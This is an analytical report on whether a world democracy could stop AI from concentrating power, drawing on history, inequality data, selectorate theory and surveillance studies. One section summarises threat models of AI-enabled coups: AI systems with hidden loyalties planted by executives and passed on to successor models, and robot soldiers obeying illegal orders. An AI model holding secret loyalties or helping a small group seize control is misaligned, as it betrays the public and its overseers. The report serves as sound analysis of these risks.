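# Could a strong, egalitarian world democracy prevent advanced technology from concentrating economic and military power?

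## The question and the argument behind it

World government is the idea of all humankind living under one political authority. Philosophers and campaigners have proposed it for centuries, most often as a way to prevent war. A newer argument for it concerns technology. If machines, above all artificial intelligence (AI), come to do most of the work and most of the fighting, the people who control them may no longer need everyone else's labour, taxes or military service, which would leave everyone else with little bargaining power. One proposed remedy is a world democracy strong enough to tax, regulate and disarm any group that becomes too powerful, and equal enough that no such group can buy control of it. The questions are whether this would work, whether anyone could build it in time, and whether something easier would be enough.

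The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) traces the idea of world government to before Dante, who wanted one monarch above all kings because a ruler who already owned everything would covet nothing. Immanuel Kant thought that reason called for a world republic, but in 1795 he settled for a voluntary league of free states, probably in part because he feared that a global authority would become despotic. The political scientist Mathias Koenig-Archibugi recounts in *The Universal Republic* (2024) that another Prussian, Anacharsis Cloots, sat in the French revolutionary Convention and called for a single republic of all individuals, with an assembly elected from every part of the globe. Robespierre denounced him for it, and he was guillotined at 38. World government came closest to being a mass cause in the 1940s. After Hiroshima, Albert Einstein wanted a world government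 with sole control of offensive weapons, and the United World Federalists, founded in 1947, campaigned to turn the United Nations into a federation with power over armaments. Clarence Streit's Atlantic Union Committee preferred to start with the democracies alone. The Cold War ended both plans, since Soviet leaders saw every Western proposal as an attempt to impose American capitalism on the world. The federalists of the 1940s are the closest precedent for today's argument because they were also responding to a new technology. But they feared the bomb as a danger to everyone, whereas the worry about AI is mostly about the power it could give its owners.

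### How concentrated power is now

Power is concentrated when a few people can decide matters that affect most others, and the others cannot stop or remove them. A central banker makes decisions that affect millions, but a parliament can rewrite the bank's mandate, so the banker's power is large but not concentrated in this sense. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a more extreme danger, a world where a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. The broader definition is more useful for a question about prevention, because a group that nobody can stop on matters of war or energy is already close to having that much control.

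Economic power is control over what gets produced and who gets paid. Military power is the ability to coerce others by force or to resist such coercion. Political power is the ability to make rules that others must follow. Each can be converted into the others, though with some loss. Money can fund election campaigns, soldiers can seize a treasury, and a law can give one firm a monopoly.

Economic power is the easiest of the three to measure. According to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*, the richest 0.001%, fewer than 60,000 people, own three times as much as the poorest half of humanity. Their share of all wealth has grown from close to 4% in 1995 to more than 6%, while the poorest half holds about 2%, according to Madhyamam Online's *World Inequality Report 2026 finds 0.001% own three times wealth of half*. UBS counted 3,302 billionaires in December 2026, with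 about $20 trillion between them, a rise that Haber's *12 milyarder 4 milyardan fazla insandan zengin! Servetleri 20 trilyon dolara dayandı* (2026) attributes to AI and very large stock-market flotations.

Wealth is concentrating faster at the very top. Nairametrics' *Top 10 richest people in the world as of December 2026* (2026), using Forbes figures, puts the combined wealth of the ten richest people at $2.8 trillion. All ten are American men, and at least seven of them owe their fortunes to technology companies. Elon Musk has $890 billion, more than twice as much as Jeff Bezos in second place. Musk became the first person worth over $1 trillion on June 12, 2026, when shares in his company SpaceX began trading, but fell back below that mark within two weeks, according to TASS's *Musk’s wealth is $43 bln above combined fortune of world's next three* (2026). These fortunes consist mostly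 of shares, whose price would fall if an owner tried to sell them all at once.

Armies belong to states, and judged by military spending, military power became a little less concentrated in 2025. World military spending reached $2,887 billion that year, the highest total that the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) has recorded. That is about the size of those ten fortunes, though governments spend it again every year. The United States accounted for 33%, China for 12% and Russia for 6.6%, and the top fifteen countries made up 80%. But the American share fell by 4.3 percentage points from the year before, mainly because the United States cut its military aid to other countries while much of the rest of the world was arming. Budgets are a crude measure of concentration, since they don't show how many people have to agree before anyone can use force.

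Computing power may matter more than either, if AI turns out to be as powerful as feared. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had roughly a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is located in the United States and about 10% in China. The companies that own chips aren't always the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied developers of leading models, including those two, together probably used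 less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025.

Political power is harder to quantify. The organisation 80,000 Hours counts almost six billion people living in countries without free and fair elections and a little over two billion in electoral democracies. Internationally, each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto the council's decisions, and the jurist Hans Kelsen observed in 1946 that the veto placed them above the UN's own law.

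No group yet meets the definition worldwide. No country has more than a quarter of world output and no company has as much as 1%, and 80,000 Hours adds that global income inequality has been falling. But the United States has the ten largest fortunes, a third of the world's military spending and most of the world's computing power. It also has elections, courts and competing firms, and whether any group there comes to meet the definition depends a good deal on whether those last.

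### What the proposal asks for

A strong system can impose its decisions on people who would rather ignore them. Koenig-Archibugi calls an organisation a state if it can make binding rules on an important range of issues, enforce them by coercion when necessary, and raise money through some kind of taxation. It may share all these powers with lower levels of government, so long as it has enough of them to protect people from the power of other people. It would need a lot of power to do this, because the group to be restrained might hold a quarter of the world's computing power or a third of its military spending. Kant remarked that in a world republic no single state would have the forces to fight the whole. International law today falls far short of this, because governments help enforce it only when they choose to.

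"Egalitarian" here means both equal votes and limited gaps in wealth. Koenig-Archibugi borrows a minimal test of democracy from the political scientist Robert Dahl, which requires that citizens can form organisations, speak freely and get information from more than one source, and that all adults can choose between competing candidates in free, fair and frequent elections. A country could pass that test and still have a trillionaire living in it. The proposal adds a limit on wealth because rich people can make other people's votes count for less by funding campaigns, owning newspapers and offering ministers their next jobs. There is no agreed figure for how much inequality is too much. A workable standard might be that no person or group can outspend the institutions meant to restrain it.

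The system has to be worldwide so that there is no haven outside it. A firm that faces a tax or a safety rule in one country can move its money or data centres to another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Democracy* lists capital flight and the lack of international tax rules among the reasons national governments have lost control over such matters. Koenig-Archibugi relaxes this requirement by letting a world democracy begin with a critical mass of states, provided that it can defend its citizens against outsiders and admits any population that wants to join and elects its representatives freely. It would then not have to wait for every government to join, but it would still need the United States, where most of the computing power is, and probably China, whose government would have to let its people choose their representatives in open elections.

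In this report, a system is democratic if people can remove those who rule them. This risks winning the argument by definition. If concentrated power is power that others cannot remove, then a world democracy doesn't count as concentrated power as long as it stays democratic, and the argument depends entirely on whether it would.

A *world democracy* is any system in which people everywhere have an equal say, directly or through elected representatives, in rules that bind the whole world. A *world state* is a global authority that can make binding law, enforce it by force if necessary and raise taxes, and it could be a dictatorship. Koenig-Archibugi calls a world state that is democratic, federal and open to all peoples a *universal republic*. National and local governments would still make most decisions in it. Other designs for world democracy have no central state.

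"Preventing" also needs a definition. Here it means keeping power from becoming concentrated at the world scale at all. A system that only slowed concentration would still leave power in a few hands, perhaps in thirty years instead of ten, though the delay could be worth having if other institutions used it to adapt. Reversing concentration means taking power away from people whom nobody can currently remove, and most of the almost six billion people without free elections already face that task in their own countries. 80,000 Hours gives reasons to think that advanced AI could make reversal close to impossible, a condition called entrenchment. Strikes and uprisings lose their force when machines do the work and the fighting, a government run by AI systems could keep following a dead ruler's wishes indefinitely, and a single dominant power has no foreign enemies to bring it down. Much of what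 a world democracy could offer therefore depends on establishing it before power becomes entrenched. No institution is guaranteed to succeed, so it is fair to use Koenig-Archibugi's standard, which is a reasonable chance of lasting and working as intended.

### Six premises

The case for a world democracy as the answer to concentrated power can be laid out as follows.

1. Advanced technology can let a few people rule without the cooperation of the many.
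2. They do it by disabling checks, and national checks have often failed. (A check is a person or institution able to stop, expose or remove those in power, such as a court, a free press, an opposition, or an army that can refuse orders.)
3. A world democracy with the right powers could stop them.
4. It would neither become a tyranny nor fall to capture, the process by which an institution meant to restrain a group comes to serve it.
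5. People can build it before the concentration is complete.
6. No easier arrangement would do as well.

Whether a world democracy could prevent concentration depends only on premises 3, 4 and 5. Premises 1, 2 and 6 bear on whether one is needed, and so on whether anyone should accept the drawbacks and risks of trying to build it. If the few will go on depending on the many, if national courts and parliaments can cope, or if a treaty among a few governments would be enough, then a world democracy might still be good, but the danger of concentration gives no special reason to build one.

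The argument needs all six premises to be true. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance and treated them as independent would give the whole argument about a 26% chance. The premises are not independent, though, and there is a trade-off between two of them. The more power a world democracy has to stop a dominant group (premise 3), the more power someone would gain by capturing it (premise 4). 80,000 Hours describes the same trade-off on a smaller scale, where closer government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for the companies to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

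The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the objections to world government in the older literature into doubts about its feasibility, desirability and necessity, which correspond roughly to premises 5, 4 and 6. Koenig-Archibugi argues that a universal republic is both viable, meaning that it could last and work, and achievable, meaning that there is some path to it from here. He deliberately doesn't estimate how likely it is in the foreseeable future. That is reasonable for his purposes, but premise 5 includes a deadline, and the existence of a path doesn't show that it can be completed in time. On premise 6, the remedies that 80,000 Hours lists are all much more modest than a world state. They include audits to detect AI systems with secret loyalties, wider access to the best models, and data centres in democracies other than the United States.

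None of the six covers the harm that establishing a world democracy might do. Commenting in 1756 on a plan for a federation of Europe's princes, Rousseau agreed that it was perfectly rational but thought that only a revolution could bring it about, and that the revolution might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent for ages. A defender of world democracy can reply that the alternative has become worse since then. That depends first on premise 1, because rulers who still need workers, taxpayers and soldiers have to keep at least some of them willing to cooperate.

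## How advanced technology could let a few rule without the many

Premise 1 depends partly on why rulers came to share power in the past. If they did so because they needed other people, they might stop once machines can replace those people.

### Why rulers came to share power

In the nineteenth century the propertied elites of most Western countries extended the vote to poorer men, and higher taxes followed. British taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% by 1927, and became more progressive. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise* that the elites accepted these changes mainly because they feared revolution.

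In their model, a poor majority can sometimes organise well enough to overthrow a rich elite. The elite could offer money instead of votes, but the threat soon passes, and then nothing obliges the elite to keep paying. Suppose a poor person earns 10 a year with no redistribution, would get 16 with full redistribution, and would get 13 after a revolution, because the fighting destroys some of the country's wealth. If the threat of revolution returns in one year out of five, the elite will pay only in those years, and its promise is worth about 11.2 a year on average. A patient person would rather revolt and get 13. With the vote, the poor can set taxes themselves and get 16 every year, so they have no reason to revolt. A more frequent threat makes the vote less necessary. If the threat returned in four years out of five, the promise would be worth 14.8, and the elite could prevent a revolution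 with money alone and keep power. But if machines could put down any revolt, a revolution would be worth nothing to the poor, and the elite would never have to offer either money or votes.

There is good evidence for this account from Britain. Farm labourers rioted across the English countryside between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, and the election of mid-1831 was in effect a referendum on widening the vote. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 of the riots and counted those within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies. Places with more riots nearby swung further towards candidates who favoured reform. By the lowest of their estimates, the riots explain about half of the reformers' gains since the previous election. The resulting Great Reform Act of 1832 was modest. It raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population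 to 4–6%, and the labourers who had rioted still couldn't vote. Aidt and Jensen (2011), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, found a similar pattern across Europe between 1820 and 1938, using revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure the threat of revolution.

Moritz von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams* (2026) reviews explanations for democracy and what automation would do to each. Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens aren't noticeably more democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of that fear, since strikes and riots can also frighten a government. Von Knebel's other explanations are that rulers needed soldiers, taxpayers and educated workers, and that democracy cost the rich less as the gap between rich and poor narrowed.

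The link with soldiers is the easiest to test. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They attribute the mass armies of the nineteenth century to the railway, which could move and supply them, and argue that precise long-range weapons later made such armies less desirable. In *War and endogenous democracy*, Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) argue that a conscript army is effective only if its soldiers are willing to make an effort, so rulers had to give them a reason to fight.

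Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, looked at countries where some men still lacked the vote. Without conscription, the chance that a country would extend male suffrage in a given year was about 1.5%, whether or not it was at war. With conscription it was 2.3% in peacetime and 11.9% in wartime. Britain, for example, relied on volunteers until the First World War and gave all men the vote only towards the end of that war. Governments seem to have offered votes when they were asking men to risk their lives, and a government that fights with drones would not have to make that offer. However, Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and other democratic reforms, and no sign that conscript armies protect democracies from coups, such as the Chilean coup of 1973, in which conscripts took part.

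The arguments from workers and taxpayers are plausible but less clear-cut. Wars were expensive, and citizens demanded a say in return for higher taxes. Industry came to need people who could read and calculate, which gave owners a reason to support public schooling. But von Knebel points out that schooling takes decades to produce benefits, and that a single factory owner gets few of them. Automation would weaken both arguments by making people's work less valuable and letting governments collect more of their revenue from machines and the companies that own them.

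Even so, a country's reasons for keeping the vote may differ from its reasons for granting it. Britain stopped conscripting soldiers in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took away anyone's vote. Both still needed workers, taxpayers and volunteer soldiers, so they only partly test whether people keep the vote once their government no longer needs them. Governments funded by oil come closest to being able to do without their people's work.

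### How many supporters a ruler needs

According to selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues set out in 2003, every ruler must keep a certain number of supporters satisfied. The selectorate, S, is everyone with a real say in choosing the leader and some prospect of joining the winning side. The winning coalition, W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. It might be close to half the voters in a democracy, or a few hundred officers in a military dictatorship.

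Leaders can reward supporters with private payments, which only the supporters get, or with public goods such as clean water, which everyone gets. If a leader spends a whole budget R on private payments to W supporters, each gets R/W. A budget of $100 billion would give a million supporters $100,000 each, or a thousand supporters $100 million each.

Suppose that half the budget, $50 billion, would pay for a health service worth $60,000 to each person. If the leader depends on a coalition of a million, handing out the money would give each member only $50,000, so the leader does better to fund the health service. With a coalition of a thousand, each member would get $50 million, so the leader does better to hand out the cash. A leader with few supporters therefore has little reason to spend on anyone else.

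Leaders would also rather keep the money, and a small coalition makes this easier. A supporter who helps a challenger take over has only a W/S chance of a lasting place in the new coalition, which is one in ten thousand if there are a thousand places and ten million candidates. Supporters facing such odds tend to stay loyal even when the leader pays them much less than R/W.

Automation could shrink W because many members of a dictator's coalition are there to make others obey. The leader has to reward generals, police chiefs and senior officials because they could refuse an order, and they need subordinates who will carry it out. If machines carried out the orders instead, the coalition might consist only of the people who control the machines. If the coalition shrank from a thousand people to ten, each could receive up to $10 billion from the same budget. W might not fall that far, since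 whoever supplies the chips or the electricity could become essential too.

Automation would also change where the budget comes from. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, divide a government's revenue into taxes on people's work and "free resources", such as oil or foreign aid, which come in whether people work or not. In slightly simplified notation:

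R = F + N × t × y(g)

F is the free resources, N is the population, t is the tax rate, and y(g) is what each person produces, which rises with the amount of public goods g. The leader has to fund those public goods and pay W supporters out of R.

Free speech, a free press and the right to assemble count among the public goods in this model. They make people more productive but also help them organise a revolt. A ruler who lives on taxes therefore loses money by suppressing these freedoms, while one who lives on oil loses very little. Income from AI systems that need few workers would be more like oil income.

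Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this on 108 countries between 1972 and 1994, using an index that combined civil liberties, access to radio, general strikes and the openness of government accounts. They looked at governments facing more protests, riots and strikes than five years earlier. Where the coalition was smallest, extra oil or aid income worth 10% of the economy was associated with a fall in the index over the next five years of about a fifth of the typical variation between observations. Where the coalition was large, the extra income made no measurable difference. They describe their measure of the revolutionary threat as primitive, and the correlation can't rule out other causes.

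The broader theory has a more serious problem, which is that coalition size is so closely correlated with democracy that it is hard to tell which of them leads to better government. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that the statistical method in the 2003 book attributed to coalition size any effect it shared with democracy. When they corrected the method, 33 of the 70 results they checked either lost statistical significance or reversed. This criticism applies less to the result about oil and aid, because Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found much the same pattern when they used an ordinary democracy score instead of coalition size. For premise 1, it doesn't matter much which explanation is better, since a machine-run dictatorship would have a small coalition and no democracy.

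The result for large coalitions is partly reassuring. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and remained one. Similarly, a rich AI industry would probably not turn a healthy democracy into a dictatorship just by funding the government. Someone would first have to shrink the coalition by gaining control of the army, the administration or the economy.

### How a small group could take control

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI might enable a head of state, a group of military officers or the head of an AI company to seize power. They consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, along with robots that can replace soldiers. This was far beyond the AI of April 2025, when they were writing, but they thought it might plausibly arrive within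 five or ten years.

One danger is an AI workforce that is loyal to a single leader. In one scenario, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because of tension with a foreign rival. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they obey presidential orders. The designers train them to follow both the law and the president, but never settle what they should do when the two conflict. When the president later orders them to surround the parliament, some obey. The plotters might need only a small part of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening.

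Human soldiers sometimes refuse such orders. According to Forethought, mature democracies rarely experience even an attempted coup, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Chile's conscripts show that soldiers can't be relied on to refuse, but a plotter at least has to worry that they might, and would not have that worry with machines trained to obey.

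Civilian officials can also delay or refuse an order, or tell a journalist about it. A president who replaced the electoral commission's staff with obedient software would remove that protection without using force. After a coup, the new ruler could eventually replace even the allies who had helped carry it out. The number of supporters the ruler needs to stay in power, which selectorate theory calls W, could fall almost to one.

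AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an army or a ministry while really working for somebody else. Forethought thinks executives at leading AI companies are the most likely people to arrange this, especially once AI has replaced the employees who might notice. Companies already use AI to help develop AI, so one disloyal system could make its successors disloyal too, including systems that an army buys years later, when an inspection might come too late.

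In 2025 it would have been very difficult to give a prominent AI system hidden loyalties without anyone finding out. More capable AI could make such loyalties harder to detect, but it could also help inspectors find them. Detection depends largely on whether outside inspectors get tools and access as good as the company's.

A small group with exclusive access to the strongest AI might not need loyal machines in the army. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. Such a group might use them to break into the army's computers, design new weapons in secret, or plan an election campaign and legal manoeuvres that no opponent could match.

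Fewer companies might have access to advanced AI, either because fewer can afford to compete or because a government merges their work into one national project. Access could also narrow within each company. Managers might restrict the most dangerous abilities to a handful of people for good safety reasons, then exempt themselves from the restrictions. Ordinary researchers have access today because the company needs their work, but it may no longer need them once AI can do AI research.

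That last change could also produce a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the rest of the world. Better AI would speed up AI research, which would produce better AI sooner. Suppose one company automates its research six months before its closest rival, and the work then goes ten times as fast. By the time the rival automates its own research, the leader has made five years of progress at the old pace.

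The rival then speeds up as well, so the leader may not pull away permanently. The outcome depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. But a company that is far enough ahead could use its lead to buy up chips, sabotage its competitors, or lobby for rules that hold them back.

To rule without the many, a small group would have to turn AI software into physical power. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its own research and then most other work, attracts trillions of dollars and builds a vast industry of factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots make weapons. A national leader could do something similar with the military's budget. If either took over the country with the most advanced AI, they might then be able to dominate other countries.

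A technological lead is decisive only if it is large enough to overcome every rival's means of retaliation and its holder is willing to use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't take over the world. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders had to answer to voters who had just been through a war.

### What stands in the way

So far, no company has had the strongest AI to itself. In June 2026 the US government restricted models from two competing companies within a few weeks. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Developers of freely downloadable models have generally trailed the leaders by only months. As long as this continues,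 anyone who uses AI to seize power will face opponents with AI that is nearly as good.

However, a gap of a few months may not stay small. In the example above, a six-month gap was worth five years. A downloaded model is also of limited use without the computers to run it, and a few American companies own most of those. Competition between companies also does little to stop a president whose robot soldiers obey illegal orders, because robots from different manufacturers could still have the same commander.

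Physical limits are a better reason to expect slower change. Software can spread in a day, but robots need factories, and data centres need chips and power stations. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, which could fall below $1 after manufacturers scale up production. Robots would then be much cheaper than most workers, if they could do the work, but scaling up takes time and is hard to hide. Von Knebel expects drones to reduce the need for soldiers in the near term but not eliminate it.

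These limits apply mainly to a group that has to build its own forces. A company would need factories, suppliers and a good deal of secrecy. A head of state already has an army and would only have to automate enough of it. Hackers who took over an army's existing robots would not need factories.

Governments can also overrule companies. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred every foreign national from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Xinhua reports in *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and that the company concluded it could comply only by switching both models off for all its customers, including Americans. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that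 a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities.

Two weeks later the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports the terms the commerce secretary described in a letter. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on the release of future models.

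This is strong evidence that an AI company in 2026 could not simply defy its own government. The company's staff, offices and bank accounts were within reach of American law. It is weaker evidence about a future company that needs few staff and has powerful machines of its own.

The episode also moved power from a company to a few government officials, who for several days decided which organisations could use one of the most capable AI systems in the world. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive safety testing but objected to "the idea of the government picking the customers", CNA reported. The officials may have had good reasons, but the arrangement was a mild form of the exclusive access that worries Forethought. Customers in other countries lost the models because of a decision their own governments had no vote in.

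Even when companies compete with each other, executives have a great deal of power within them. Forethought thinks that employees would find it hard to stop a chief executive who demanded unrestricted access to the best AI systems. The main restraint today is that the company still needs its researchers, who can resign or go to the press. That restraint will weaken as AI does more of the research.

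Premise 1 therefore holds as a claim about what technology could make possible. If machines can do the work of soldiers, officials and most other workers, a ruler will need far fewer supporters, and past rulers who needed fewer supporters generally shared less with everyone else. The person most likely to benefit is a head of state, who already has an army and can give orders to AI companies, or someone who controls the systems that army relies on. A company that tried to dominate the world alone would face more obstacles, though fast enough progress in AI research could remove some of them.

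But in a democracy, people who are no longer needed still have votes, courts, newspapers and the freedom to organise, and anyone who wants to rule without these people has to disable those protections first.

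## Surveillance and the suppression of opposition

Votes, courts and newspapers protect people who can organise to use them. An opposition has to find members, agree on a plan and choose a day to act, and until then it is weak. Surveillance can help a ruler discover it early and stop it by frightening a few organisers, before stopping it might require soldiers to fire on a crowd, which they may refuse to do. Surveillance also affects people the police never catch, since anyone who suspects that a colleague is an informer will hesitate to suggest a strike. Premise 2 is that the few take control by disabling checks, and surveillance can disable an opposition before it is big enough to be a check.

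### East Germany

East Germany, a communist state of about 16 million people, relied on this kind of prevention more than on open violence. It founded its secret police, the Stasi, in 1950 and expanded it after a wave of strikes and demonstrations in June 1953. By the 1980s the Stasi had around 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 informers (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, 2019). The historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs puts the number of informers higher, at about 189,000 in 1989 (Deutsche Welle, *Citizen Spies*, 2008).

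The informers were ordinary people who kept their jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. The Stasi chose them and usually turned volunteers away. Its own staff, dressed in postal uniforms, filtered all the country's mail at 15 sorting offices, according to the online archive Stasi-Mediathek. The Stasi could have people arrested, but it often preferred quieter methods. It might take away the university place of a student with the wrong opinions, keep a worker from ever being promoted, or spread damaging stories among a critic's friends, with just enough truth to be believable. Relatives often got into trouble as well.

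Lichter and colleagues studied how Stasi surveillance affected people in the long run. Comparing places with many and few informers could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people already distrusted the state. East Germany's 15 districts had no power to make laws, but each district's Stasi office decided how to watch its territory. The number of informers could therefore change sharply at a district border where little else changed. Lichter and colleagues compared counties on either side of these borders, using only the part of each county's informer density that they could predict from the rest of its district. The informers who did the actual spying made up 0.12% of the population in the least-watched county and 1.03% in the most-watched, with an average of 0.38%.

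The researchers then followed East Germans in a household survey from 1990 to 2010, grouping them by where they had lived just before the Berlin Wall fell. They report the effects of a one-standard-deviation increase in the density of informers, which is a typical difference between counties and slightly over a third of the average density. It lowered people's trust in strangers by 0.1 of a standard deviation, in surveys taken well over a decade after the Stasi had gone. It also made people less interested in politics and less likely to intend to vote, reduced their earnings by €84 a month, and increased the share of their time spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points.

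The main doubt is whether something other than surveillance changed at the borders. But the effects were larger where a border cut through an old province whose people shared a culture, whereas older cultural differences would have made them smaller there. The effect on trust is small for any one person. The study also can't show how many protests the Stasi prevented, since it measures attitudes only after 1989. It does suggest that surveillance can weaken an opposition long after it ends, because people who distrust strangers and ignore politics are harder to organise. A world democracy that admitted the former subjects of such a state would need them to vote and to hold its leaders to account.

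### Facial recognition in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested more directly whether surveillance reduces protest. They matched 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports, with the facial-recognition contracts that local police and security agencies signed. One 2018 contract, in Heilongjiang province, called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

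Police bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 of a standard deviation in the next quarter. The increase was nearly twice as large when Beraja and colleagues used only the unrest that they could attribute to the weather.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy the technology where they expect unrest. Beraja and colleagues again used the weather, which affects whether people protest, especially on days when there is unrest elsewhere in China. They found that weather favouring unrest had less effect where police had already built up more facial recognition. One standard deviation more of the technology reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras reduced it by at least half. Cameras alone made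 no measurable difference, and neither did the AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies.

A year after buying the technology, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. Selectorate theory gives reason to worry about this change, because a ruler with fewer police officers has fewer people to keep loyal.

The suppliers also gained. In the two years after winning its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Many of these were for commercial customers such as shops. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression was therefore helping to fund better technology, some of which could be used for further repression.

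The evidence that the purchases reduced unrest is good but not conclusive. Police chose where to buy, so the areas that bought most may have differed in other ways. In some versions of the test, the result for facial recognition without cameras is only borderline statistically significant. In average weather, areas with more of both technologies had somewhat more unrest, perhaps because earlier unrest had prompted the purchases. Censorship could also distort the news reports, although the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest. Beraja and colleagues don't think that China owes its stability mainly to AI. Since China was already a one-party state, the study can't show that surveillance would turn a democracy into one.

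### The cost of watching people

East Germany had one full-time Stasi employee for roughly every 190 inhabitants. At that ratio, the United States, with about 340 million people, would need 1.8 million. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) assumes a wage of $20.05 an hour for people who copy information from medical forms. At that wage, 1.8 million employees would cost about $72 billion a year, or just over $210 per inhabitant, not counting informers.

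For automated surveillance there is a rough estimate from March 2026 by the podcaster Dwarkesh, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. The United States has about 100 million security cameras. Suppose an AI model examines one picture from each camera every ten seconds, each picture takes 1,000 tokens (the units in which such models process text and images), and a million tokens cost 10 cents. Then the cost for one camera is:

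3.15 million pictures × 1,000 tokens × $0.10 per million tokens ≈ $315 a year

For all the cameras, this comes to about $30 billion a year, or $90 per inhabitant. Paying people $20.05 an hour to watch one camera around the clock would cost about $176,000 a year. Even if each person could watch twenty screens at once, this would cost nearly $9,000 per camera, 28 times as much as the model.

The total depends a lot on the model's price. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) lists early-2026 prices of $0.28 to $3 per million input tokens, which would raise the yearly bill to between $88 billion and $950 billion. But prices are falling fast, and Dwarkesh expects the cost of a given level of ability to fall tenfold each year, which would cut a $30 billion bill to $300 million in two years.

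The estimate also leaves out the cost of collecting the video and checking what the model finds. A hundred million cameras would produce 864 billion pictures a day, so even one false alarm per million pictures would mean 864,000 false alarms a day. Checking can use up much of the saving. In the study of medical forms, reading 10,000 of them cost $1,480 by hand and $122 by model, but $722 when people verified the model's doubtful answers. A democracy that cares about mistakes has to pay for this checking, while a ruler willing to punish innocent people can skip it.

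The comparison with the Stasi is loose, because Stasi employees did much besides watching people, and an informer could report a conversation at a kitchen table that no street camera would pick up. But much private conversation now takes place in writing, and models can read it. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) found that models can link anonymous accounts to one another and to real people on a large scale, which used to take expensive manual work. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* points out that paying officials to read irrelevant records wastes public money. That expense once protected most people's privacy even where the law didn't, but the protection is disappearing.

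### What limits surveillance

The Stasi did not save the East German state. Dissent grew during the 1980s, the Berlin Wall fell on November 9, 1989, and that winter citizens seized the Stasi's offices before its staff could destroy all the files. The Stasi Records Agency counted 111 kilometres of documents and 41 million index cards. The government had plenty of information but too few people willing to use force. Soviet troops had crushed the 1953 uprising but stayed in their barracks in 1989, and the guards at the Wall did not shoot.

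East Germany collapsed despite very dense surveillance, but that is less reassuring if machines could someday make the arrests and guard the border.

Democracies also watch their citizens, but their courts and legislatures sometimes limit this surveillance. On June 29, 2026, the US Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about "geofence" warrants, which police use to request a company's data on every phone near a place at a certain time. After a 2019 robbery in Virginia, police asked Google for data on phones within about 500 feet of the building during one hour. Google sent anonymous data on 19 users and later identified three, including Okello Chatrie, who police say confessed. Google received its first such request in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to Jacobs in *The Supreme Court just ruled that police need a warrant*.

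The court held, six to three, that obtaining this data is a search under the Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, so police generally need a warrant. The Justice Department had argued that people give up their privacy when they let a company collect their data. The court rejected this argument for location history because sharing it is "the automatic price of conventional cell-phone usage" (quoted in Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026).

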